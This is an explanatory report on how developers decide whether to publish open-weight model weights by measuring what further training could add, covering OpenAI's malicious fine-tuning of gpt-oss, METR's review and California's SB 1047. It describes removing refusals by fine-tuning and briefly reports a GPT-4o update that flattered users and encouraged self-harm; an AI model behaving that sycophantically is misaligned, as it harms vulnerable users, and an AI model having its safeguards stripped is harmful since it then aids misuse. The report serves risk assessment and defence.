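# Release rules for open-weight AI models based on what further training can make them do

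## The decision and the measurement behind it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers reach the model only through a website or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. Others publish them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models and Alibaba with Qwen. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and code, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

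Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to decide whether the model is safe to give to everyone. Tests of the model as it will ship don't show what it could do after further training, which anyone who downloads the weights can carry out. A model released as a chat assistant may become a capable agent, for example. A few developers and evaluators therefore do the extra training themselves before release and compare the model's scores before and after. A release rule sets who gets the weights, and when, based on that comparison.

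### What publication gives up

Nobody can recall published weights. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but people who already have the files can pass them on. *AI Model Weights*, a background chapter by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, includes the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator who could stop the copying. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

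In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

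Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the protection that a developer builds around it. On a hosted service, every request passes through the developer's servers, where one classifier can block a dangerous question before it reaches the model and another can block the answer before it reaches the user. Staff can also read the logs, check who a customer is and close an account. None of these safeguards is part of the weights, which are all someone needs to run the model on a private machine. If the developer supplies a filter with the download, the user can leave it switched off. Because the requests never reach the developer, it cannot see a pattern of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

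Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard remains after the weights are downloaded. But malicious users can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of chosen examples) to undo its safety training or make it better at a harmful task, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best of these withstand several hundred steps when outside teams attack them. They add that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

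Serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they also note that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version, which ordinary users then only need to download.

### From assistant to agent

An assistant replies to a message, and a person decides what to do with the reply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent roughly as a system that makes plans, works through a task in many steps and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. The same weights can serve in either role. The difference at the time of use is a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that carries out the actions specified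 in the model's output and feeds the results back to it.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for software repair. The model receives a bug report and a folder of code. At each turn it writes some reasoning and one tool call, such as listing a directory, editing a file or running a test. The scaffold runs the call and adds the output to the history that the model reads before its next turn. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches the limit of 150 turns. A grader then runs tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

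A model can know a lot about programming and still do badly at repairing software. When Song and colleagues were training their model, about a fifth of the early runs used up their allowance without submitting anything, and 24.3% of those runs already contained a working repair. The model kept writing and rewriting tests instead of submitting its work.

Reinforcement learning can teach the missing part. The model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two forms of this training. The first covers single replies, so its horizon is one step. The model sees a prompt, produces an answer *a* and receives a reward *r(a)*, and training aims to maximise the expected reward, E[*r(a)*]. The second, agentic reinforcement learning,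 covers a whole sequence of steps. At step *t* the world is in a state *s_t*, of which the model sees only part. The model takes an action *a_t*, which may be text or a tool call, and the state changes. Training aims to maximise E[Σ γ^t R(*s_t*, *a_t*)], the expected sum of rewards over all the steps, where the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A success at the end therefore also reinforces the early actions that led to it, such as opening the right file.

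The reward can be simple. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, researchers at Surge AI, which sells training data, scored each attempt at a coding task by the fraction of the requested checks it passed. An attempt that passed 3 out of 12 scored 0.25, and one that broke any feature that worked before scored zero. The model attempted each task eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average.

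Song and colleagues showed how much such training can improve a model. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding assistant that solved 6.2% of the 500 real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They first trained it to imitate successful runs by two other models, using about 60,000 examples, which raised its score to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%, so most of the gain came from imitation. The 6.2% comes from an earlier publication that used a different scaffold, which may account for some of the gain, though probably not much.

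### The quantities

The shipped score, S, is how well a model does on a set of agent tasks in the form in which the developer would release it. The fine-tuning budget, B, is the compute, data, skill and time that the evaluator assumes a later user could spend. The trained ceiling, C(B), is the best score the model can reach on the same tasks after further training within that budget. The training gap is the difference:

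G = C(B) − S

With no budget, the ceiling equals the shipped score. A larger budget can't lower the ceiling because a user can leave money unspent, so G is at least zero.

The Surge AI experiment further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, and tested it on Terminal-Bench 3, a set of 74 hard tasks that an agent carries out mostly at a command line. The published model scored 1.4%, so S = 1.4. The budget was one pass through 1,700 expert-written tasks on 64 Nvidia H200 processors. After this training the model scored 12.1%, so C(B) = 12.1 and G = 10.7 percentage points. Surge AI has a commercial interest in a large gain, and each score comes from a single run, but the design is clean because the team fixed the final version of the model in advance and tuned no settings on the benchmarks.

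G depends on the benchmark as well as the model. The same training run produced a gap of 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software issues, and 20.0 points on SWE-Marathon, which has only 20 very long tasks. S can also be uncertain. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the public leaderboard gave the model 31.0% before this further training, while Mehta and colleagues measured 26.5% with the same harness, so the gap is 12.4 or 16.9 points depending on which starting score is used.

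The ceiling is even harder to measure, because it depends on the recipe as well as the budget. Song and colleagues reached 61.4%, but they list four earlier projects that trained the same Qwen2.5-Coder model by imitation and reported between 20.6% and 40.2% with a single attempt per task. An evaluator who had tried only one of those earlier recipes would have put the ceiling far too low. Any real training run gives only a lower bound on C(B), and the result depends partly on the skill of the people training the model. Choosing the best point in a run after the fact can instead put the ceiling too high. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), a project that builds training environments for coding agents, reinforcement learning took Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on a multilingual benchmark. A peak fits the definition of a ceiling, but on a noisy curve it is likely to be partly luck.

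The baseline, O, is the score of the existing open agent or set of tools against which the evaluator compares the new one. Evaluators need a baseline to judge marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. NTIA also compares against closed models and ordinary technologies such as search engines, so two evaluators can both refer to marginal risk but use different baselines.

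The capability threshold, T, is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety policy demands stronger measures or no release. The developer fixes it in advance, usually in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. No benchmark measures that directly, so somebody has to judge which score corresponds to it. For cybersecurity, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), treats poor results as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills, but does not treat good results as proof that it has reached the threshold. Writing T as a number beside C(B) makes the comparison much easier to follow, but hides this judgement.

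### Refusals and skill

Further training can raise a score by stopping the model from refusing or by making it better at the task. Both increase G, so G alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

Two hypothetical models each solve 4% of a set of tasks as released and 40% after training, so S, C(B) and G are the same for both. The first refuses 90% of the tasks and solves 40% of those it attempts. The second attempts every task and fails 96% of them. If the released models are trained only to stop refusing, and the refused tasks are no harder than the others, the first model's score rises to 40% while the second's stays at 4%.

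This extra measurement scores the model without its refusals but with no new training in the task, and it splits the gap in two. The part from S to this middle score is ability the weights already had, and the part from the middle score to C(B) is skill that somebody had to add. Wallace and colleagues make the same separation within what they call malicious fine-tuning, which is training a model before release as a capable misuser might. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals to nearly 0% while its general ability held up. The shipped model had scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to answer. It had never refused on the cybersecurity tests, and even training aimed at cybersecurity skill gained little there. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the Llama and Qwen families in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Removing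 safeguards sharply raised compliance with dangerous requests but barely changed scores on tests of the relevant knowledge.

The part of a gap that comes from refusals should be read differently from the part that comes from skill. When refusals make up the gap, the shipped score is almost no guide to what the weights can do, and a small budget is enough to close the gap. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation. When the gap is in skill, the budget matters a great deal, because a user needs suitable tasks, a way of grading them and the computing power to run many attempts. The user need not be malicious. Surge AI was training a better programmer, and that kind of general improvement can carry over to harmful uses that nobody intended.

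"Skill" also covers both knowledge and the habit of finishing work, and Kimi K2.7 Code seems to have gained more of the second. Before the further training, its median failed run on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and its mistakes were careless ones, such as forgetting a requirement or writing a check that covered only the easy cases. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to complete tasks whose content it mostly understood. They closely read only runs on tasks that the trained model newly solved, where one would expect to find improvement, so their conclusion is plausible but not established. If it is right, some skill gaps may take less training to close than a low score at release suggests.

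### Three release rules

Developers can turn these measurements into a decision in at least three ways, and the same model can pass under one and fail under another. Under the threshold rule, developers compare C(B) with T and withhold the weights if the trained model would reach the dangerous level. Under the baseline rule, they compare C(B) with O and judge the release by how far the trained model would surpass existing open agents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports both comparisons for gpt-oss. Under the staged-access rule, developers use G to decide how to open access, so a model with a large gap goes first to vetted partners, then to a hosted service, and only later, if at all, is released as downloadable weights.

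## OpenAI's fine-tuning test of gpt-oss before its release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes, along with a study in which its researchers tried to fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible. In the study, Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated the potential for misuse by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. The study is the clearest published case of a developer measuring how dangerous further training could make a model and then using the result in a release decision.

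### The assumed adversary

The fine-tuning budget B in this study is that of a skilled and well-funded team. Wallace and colleagues assume that the team understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data in a harmful field and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They also assume that it can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. A team that could would gain little from downloading gpt-oss.

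This adversary is not far behind OpenAI in raw computing power. The gpt-oss model card puts the training run for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. If an hour costs two dollars to rent, that comes to $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the adversary's budget. The adversary falls short mainly in know-how, data and the many experiments that come before a successful run.

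The researchers used the same reinforcement-learning methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few outsiders could match these methods, so as far as technique goes, the estimate of what an attacker could achieve is more likely to be too high than too low. One kind of training cut refusals to nearly 0%, and the other aimed to improve the model's skill in a particular field. For biology, the researchers trained it on expert-level problems with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs from a terminal. OpenAI published only this general outline and did not release the trained versions.

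### Tests and comparison models

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so the biology tests are stand-ins. Most of their questions are harmless on their own and cover steps where people tend to get stuck, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.

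The main cybersecurity test used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a program and recover hidden text. The model trained on the easier challenges, and the researchers held back the professional-level ones for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an agent must chain several steps into a complete operation. The model could browse the web, so they blocked sites that carried solutions, and they saw no cheating through the browser.

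The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High threshold in both fields. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, which shows roughly what an attacker could get out of a closed service by tricking it or by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts.

The open comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. To estimate what browsing adds to an open model, Wallace and colleagues also ran Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently builds on DeepSeek R1. They had human expert scores for the biology tests but not for the cybersecurity tests, although they expect that a professional could solve every cyber range and most of the challenges.

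### Biology: better, but weak at troubleshooting

Training raised many of the biology scores considerably. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so only a small part of it comes from new biological skill. The table compares the trained model's results on the four internal tests with expert scores, some of which come from the model card.

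| Test | Task | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
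| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is uncertain. OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best model on the tacit-knowledge test. The card covers the released version of gpt-oss and the paper covers a near-final one, so their figures may differ. Some of these tests also have margins of error several points wide, so a one-point difference means little.

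The model did well on written knowledge and badly on practical troubleshooting. The researchers had noticed this weakness in early experiments and added training material to address it, but the model still fell short of the experts. TroubleshootingBench is the more informative of the two troubleshooting tests because scientists wrote it from unpublished procedures they had used themselves, so its answers can't be on the web. However, its expert score comes from only 12 people, and its comparison with humans uses only 52 questions.

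The researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its score on the tacit-knowledge test.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce biological risks, ran four further tests. The trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In the model card, however, OpenAI writes that SecureBio found the trained model "remained below" o3 in reliability and depth. That description also covers manual testing and agent-based tasks, which may explain the difference. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so OpenAI itself compared gpt-oss with those two models.

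OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training text, and an attacker might try to put it back. To check whether the filter had weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on about twice as much biology-related text. With refusals removed from both, the two models scored similarly on biology. This suggests that restoring the missing text would not bring quick gains, though the models also differ in other ways. The researchers still list extra training on such text as one reason they may have underestimated how capable an attacker could make the model.

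### Cybersecurity: little gain from any method

The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored three points below o3 on these challenges. Each score counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so it already includes some benefit from repeated attempts.

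Several other approaches did no better, including training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and having it propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. Wallace and colleagues report that no method added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. Browsing also made little difference. The model never tried to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.

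No model solved any of the cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that there were some successes with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that there were none. Scores of zero are good evidence that a model can't yet carry out a whole operation alone. They can't measure how much further training improves a model, because it could improve a good deal and still score zero.

Real attackers can also retry. Wallace and colleagues therefore estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need before it had solved 75% of the professional challenges at least once, using the formula

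pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how much each retry adds. Attempts are independent when α = 1, while a smaller α means that later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts, which would imply a success rate per attempt of about 0.4% if α = 1 and about 7% if α = 0.5.

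An attacker searching a private copy of some software for weaknesses could make 367 attempts, but that many failures against a live system would probably attract attention. The number is also rough. OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge for the model card, and if the curve rests on similar data, 367 is more than twenty times the largest number of attempts observed. The formula also assumes that the model would solve every challenge given enough attempts. If it can't solve some of them, the true number is higher, or no number of attempts is enough.

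### The two questions behind the release

In the model card, OpenAI framed the decision around whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release, but they did not claim to settle the risk level themselves.

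The Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI body, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the trained model fell short of the High threshold. The comparison with o3 supports this. If o3 is below High and the trained gpt-oss is generally no better than o3, then gpt-oss should be below High too. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly and on the tests capturing the abilities that matter.

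When OpenAI began the work, DeepSeek R1 was the main open rival. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before it finished, and OpenAI cites their performance as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier of open models in biology. No open model led on every test. The same gpt-oss scores would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI compared the trained ceiling of gpt-oss, C(B) in the training-gap notation, with the shipped scores of rival models, which it did not give the same training. The one exception was a biology test where it used special prompts to get past the rivals' refusals. The rivals also mostly had no browser. A model's ceiling can't be lower than its shipped score, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it was and overstates what its release would add.

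Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that had no extra training errs on the side of caution for OpenAI's conclusion. If gpt-oss led only slightly in that comparison, its lead would probably shrink or disappear once the rivals had extra training too. Wallace and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between the released gpt-oss, without browsing, and the other open models. On most tests, they found an open model that performed at or near the level of gpt-oss.

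OpenAI trained only gpt-oss in this experiment, so the results can't rule out that an attacker with a better recipe would gain more from gpt-oss than from its rivals. They also don't show how close the rivals could come to High after further training. Nor do the scores measure how easy a model is to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so far more people can run it than can run the largest open models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could affect marginal risk, and they warn that a series of releases could bring open models to the High level without any one of them making a large jump.

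### What the study assumed about agents

OpenAI left AI self-improvement out of the malicious fine-tuning. A model rates High in this category if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Wallace and colleagues explained that gpt-oss was nowhere near that level and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to raise its agentic abilities much, because its original training had already included many software and research tasks.

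OpenAI ran both the released model and the refusal-free version on software and research tests. It found that o3 and o4-mini were the best models overall, but gpt-oss was only two points behind o4-mini on one test, in which models must reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff.

gpt-oss's distance from the threshold is a sound reason to spend the effort elsewhere. The claim about fine-tuning is weaker because it is a prediction the study never tested. A model that has had plenty of agent training can still have room to improve. Surge AI later improved Kimi K2.7 Code, a model already built for coding. That result makes the general argument doubtful, though it doesn't show that gpt-oss would have improved as much.

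The cybersecurity results raise the same problem, because most of the failures had little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that the model managed its time badly, misunderstood the limits of its tools, ignored useful hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. They describe these as failures of general agentic capability. They are not surprised that training on security challenges helped little, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent.

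The same facts also fit another explanation, that the cybersecurity result is the ceiling for only one type of training. The model was held back by its general skill as an agent, but the extra training consisted of a limited set of hacking puzzles. The researchers did not try training it on long, varied tasks that reward careful time management, which would have addressed that weakness directly. Another team with the same budget might have reached a higher score by making the model a better agent in general.

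Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless training can also produce dangerous skills, but their experiments targeted only the dangerous fields. For a model released as a weak agent, harmless training may be the more important route to those skills, because companies have strong commercial reasons to train better agents.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method before it ran the final experiments. The experts were SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They saw an early draft, results from the same kind of training on o4-mini, and non-public details of the training data. They also had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers.

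OpenAI would consider only suggestions from the review that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights or consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. One case METR describes as out of scope is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

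METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its account. METR changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft. The passage concerned the criteria for High, the only urgent matter METR was still dissatisfied with.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Four of the urgent ones concerned getting more out of the model or describing the attempt better:

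- train on material closer to the ProtocolQA test
- show how scores change with more attempts
- state what resources the attacker has
- separate failures caused by refusal from failures of ability

Another asked for robustness checks on ProtocolQA itself. The last asked OpenAI to state clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

In response to the review, OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated how well models did, and tested all the models again. It also added training material on finding errors in lab procedures. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, about criteria, as partly addressed.

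It is unclear how many of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on getting more out of the model, two of six on extra tests, none of one on safeguards and one of three on other information. METR cites the model card for the figure of nine, but the card has no separate count for METR. OpenAI reports there that it received 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

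The difference of one is most likely due to the recommendation about criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR does not count as fully done. Other figures are also inconsistent. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves five for SecureBio and Kang, but subtracting METR's six urgent ones from the 12 urgent ones leaves six. OpenAI's list of implemented recommendations also has ten entries, not 11. The two organisations probably grouped or labelled some items differently. On either count, OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations.

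The trained model beat the experts on long-form questions and fell short of them on both troubleshooting tests. On tacit knowledge, it passed one expert score and missed the other. OpenAI calls some of these expert scores "indicative thresholds" but gives no rule for combining them into a verdict. That missing rule matters more than the number of tests the model passed, because the first release question depends on it.

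OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, and METR describes it as close to High. ProtocolQA therefore looked especially important to the verdict on any later model. The review also recommended dropping the test from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measures something the other tests miss.

When METR first asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that also weighs threat models and safeguards. METR asked again after publication, and OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Setting a threshold in advance guards against moving it to suit a result, but outsiders can't check whether it was moved if they never see it. METR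 suggests that developers regularly update concrete thresholds and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that relies on them.

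## Treating the trained ceiling as the released capability

Under the threshold rule, a developer judges a release as if it were publishing the strongest model that others could make from the weights. OpenAI applied this rule to gpt-oss-120b by asking first whether an attacker could train the model up to the High level.

### How the rule works

A developer who follows the rule goes through five steps:

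1. Choose a dangerous field, such as cybersecurity, and a set of tasks that test ability in it.
2. Fix T as a score on those tasks.
3. Fix the budget B.
4. Train the model within B, both to stop refusing and to get better at the tasks, and record the best score as C(B).
5. Release the weights if C(B) is below T, and otherwise withhold them.

The developer has to set the threshold T and the budget B before the training, because a developer who already knows the score can pick values that let the model through. The developer repeats the steps for each dangerous field, and failing in any one of them stops the release.

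The decision does not depend on the shipped score S. If T is 40%, a model that scores 30% as shipped and 35% after training passes, while one that goes from 5% to 45% fails, even though it looks much safer at release.

A training run can understate the ceiling, so a score above T is stronger evidence that the ceiling exceeds T than a score below T is that it doesn't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises this problem for tests of open-weight models in general. If evaluations are better at detecting danger than at ruling it out, a developer can't easily tell when release is too risky. One response is to release only when C(B) is well below T, with a margin based on how much such tests tend to understate the ceiling.

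### The case for it

A developer that publishes a model's weights also releases any capabilities that others can cheaply add through further training. If anyone can train a weak agent into a strong one for a thousand dollars, a company that releases the weak agent has in effect released the strong one at that price. Safeguards inside the weights can raise the price, but Casper and colleagues warn that enough fine-tuning can undo any of them. OpenAI accepts the principle, writing in the gpt-oss model card that testing should cover a "reasonable range" of ways in which a malicious party could feasibly modify an open model.

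The rule also gives developers a reason to work on protections that last. Training a model to refuse lowers S but barely changes C(B), so it doesn't help the model pass. Removing dangerous material from the original training data might help, because the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered text resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models given safeguards afterwards. Casper and colleagues describe more mixed results. Filtering reduced knowledge of biological risks in some models but made little difference in gpt-oss, and it may not work for hacking, where offensive and defensive skills overlap. Measuring C(B) would show a developer whether its filtering had worked.

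Some of this reasoning also applies to closed models. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the model's safeguards. But these companies still hold the weights, so they can inspect a customer's training data or withdraw the service.

### A lower bar for open models

The framework by Tse and colleagues applies the same idea more broadly. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company whose own open-weight model releases the framework would affect.

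The framework takes its thresholds from a companion document on AI models in general. "Red lines" in that document mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger measures. To adapt them to open models, Tse and colleagues consider four things together:

- the settings in which people use the model
- the people, accidents or faults that could cause harm
- the abilities that make the harm possible
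- society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover

Evaluators can judge a closed model's abilities as its provider runs it, with safeguards such as refusal training and monitoring, but they should judge an open model's abilities by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues call such worst-case tests a necessary step before an open release.

They also want lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because the controls on a hosted service prevent some harm, while a single open release reaches every kind of user at once. Tse and colleagues add that thresholds for open models might rise over time if the user community becomes good at finding and fixing threats.

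The lower threshold from Tse and colleagues overlaps with the threshold rule. They apply it to a model's capability as released, which is close to S. Since C(B) = S + G, the rule's condition C(B) ≥ T is the same as S ≥ T − G, which lowers the threshold for S by the size of the training gap. If T is 40% and further training adds 30 points, a model that scores 10% at release already fails.

The lack of monitoring and account controls is a separate reason that would justify a lower T even for a developer who has measured C(B). But a developer who measures C(B) and also lowers T because people can fine-tune the model has counted fine-tuning twice. Tse and colleagues don't separate the two reasons or specify how much lower T should be.

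### Whose budget counts

The choice of training budget can decide whether a model may be released. Tse and colleagues describe four types of actor who might use an open model. The table approximately matches each type with a budget from the earlier experiments and adds capability ceilings for a hypothetical model.

| Actor | What the actor can do | Comparable budget | Hypothetical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
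| Ordinary users | Run the model and use published tricks to get past its refusals | No training | 12% |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune on a single machine with public tools | Tens of dollars to strip out safeguards | 22% |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agent software around it | Surge AI's run on 64 processors | 36% |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | The seven-figure sum OpenAI assumed | 46% |

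With T at 40%, this model passes at the first three budgets and fails at the last. A developer can justify either publishing or withholding it, depending on whether they assume a malicious group has millions to spend. Reporting the budget at which the model crosses T would be more useful. Here, that budget lies between a professional team's and a well-resourced actor's. The remaining disagreement would be about who has that much money and wants to cause harm.

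*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests a way to approach that disagreement. Cybersecurity specialists routinely profile attackers' strategies, aims and constraints, and developers could tie their capability tests to such profiles. They would then base a budget on evidence about real groups instead of guessing.

B also has a natural upper limit, which is the cost of getting an equally dangerous model some other way. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a study of how to protect a small part of a released model from later training, concentrates on attackers with modest budgets. Attackers with much larger budgets could train or adapt a separate harmful model, so protecting the released one would matter less. Wallace and colleagues likewise left out attackers who could build their own equivalent of gpt-oss. When B is above this limit, a high C(B) is weak evidence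 of what the release contributes.

This limit requires a comparison with outside alternatives, which the rule otherwise avoids. The limit also falls as training gets cheaper. Some of the well-resourced actors that Tse and colleagues describe may already be past it, since their means match a developer's.

Large budgets matter even though few people have them, because one team can publish its trained version for everyone else. If a professional team did so with the model in the table, an ordinary user would go from 12% to 36% without doing any training. The ceiling that matters for ordinary users is the highest one reached by any team that publishes its trained version.

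People already share modified versions of open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

This evidence is much stronger for cheap changes than for expensive ones. A criminal group that spends a million dollars on a hacking model has good reason to keep it private, but a company that spends the same on a better general agent may publish it to attract customers, without intending or noticing any dangerous use. An evaluator who considers only the budgets of malicious actors could therefore set B too low.

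### Where the law has drawn the line

Lawmakers have had to decide when someone who modifies a model takes over responsibility for it from the original developer. Their decisions show how much later modification a government might hold the original developer responsible for, but they don't settle what B should be.

An early draft of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047, 2024) came very close to the threshold rule. It defined a "hazardous capability" as one that people could use to cause harms such as mass casualties with a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks, where the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a model that had the capability. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the definition included capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning. Governor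 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The final text relied instead on a duty of reasonable care, and it divided responsibility by computing power and cost. It applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Models with smaller modifications counted as "covered model derivatives", as did exact copies and copies combined with other software.

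The clause on fine-tuned derivatives is oddly worded. Read literally, it covers only copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million, which would leave out nearly all cheap fine-tuning. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads it more simply, with a fine-tuned copy remaining a derivative until it reaches the operations threshold. The law firm Foley (2024) described the July 2024 version the same way, and this reading fits the bill as a whole better.

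The original developer had several duties concerning derivatives:

- Its safety protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- The protocol had to explain how those tests dealt with later modification.
- The developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.
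- It had to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to make the actions of derivatives traceable to them.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies and derivatives they controlled, so open-weight developers would not have had to shut down copies outside their control, which would be impossible. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

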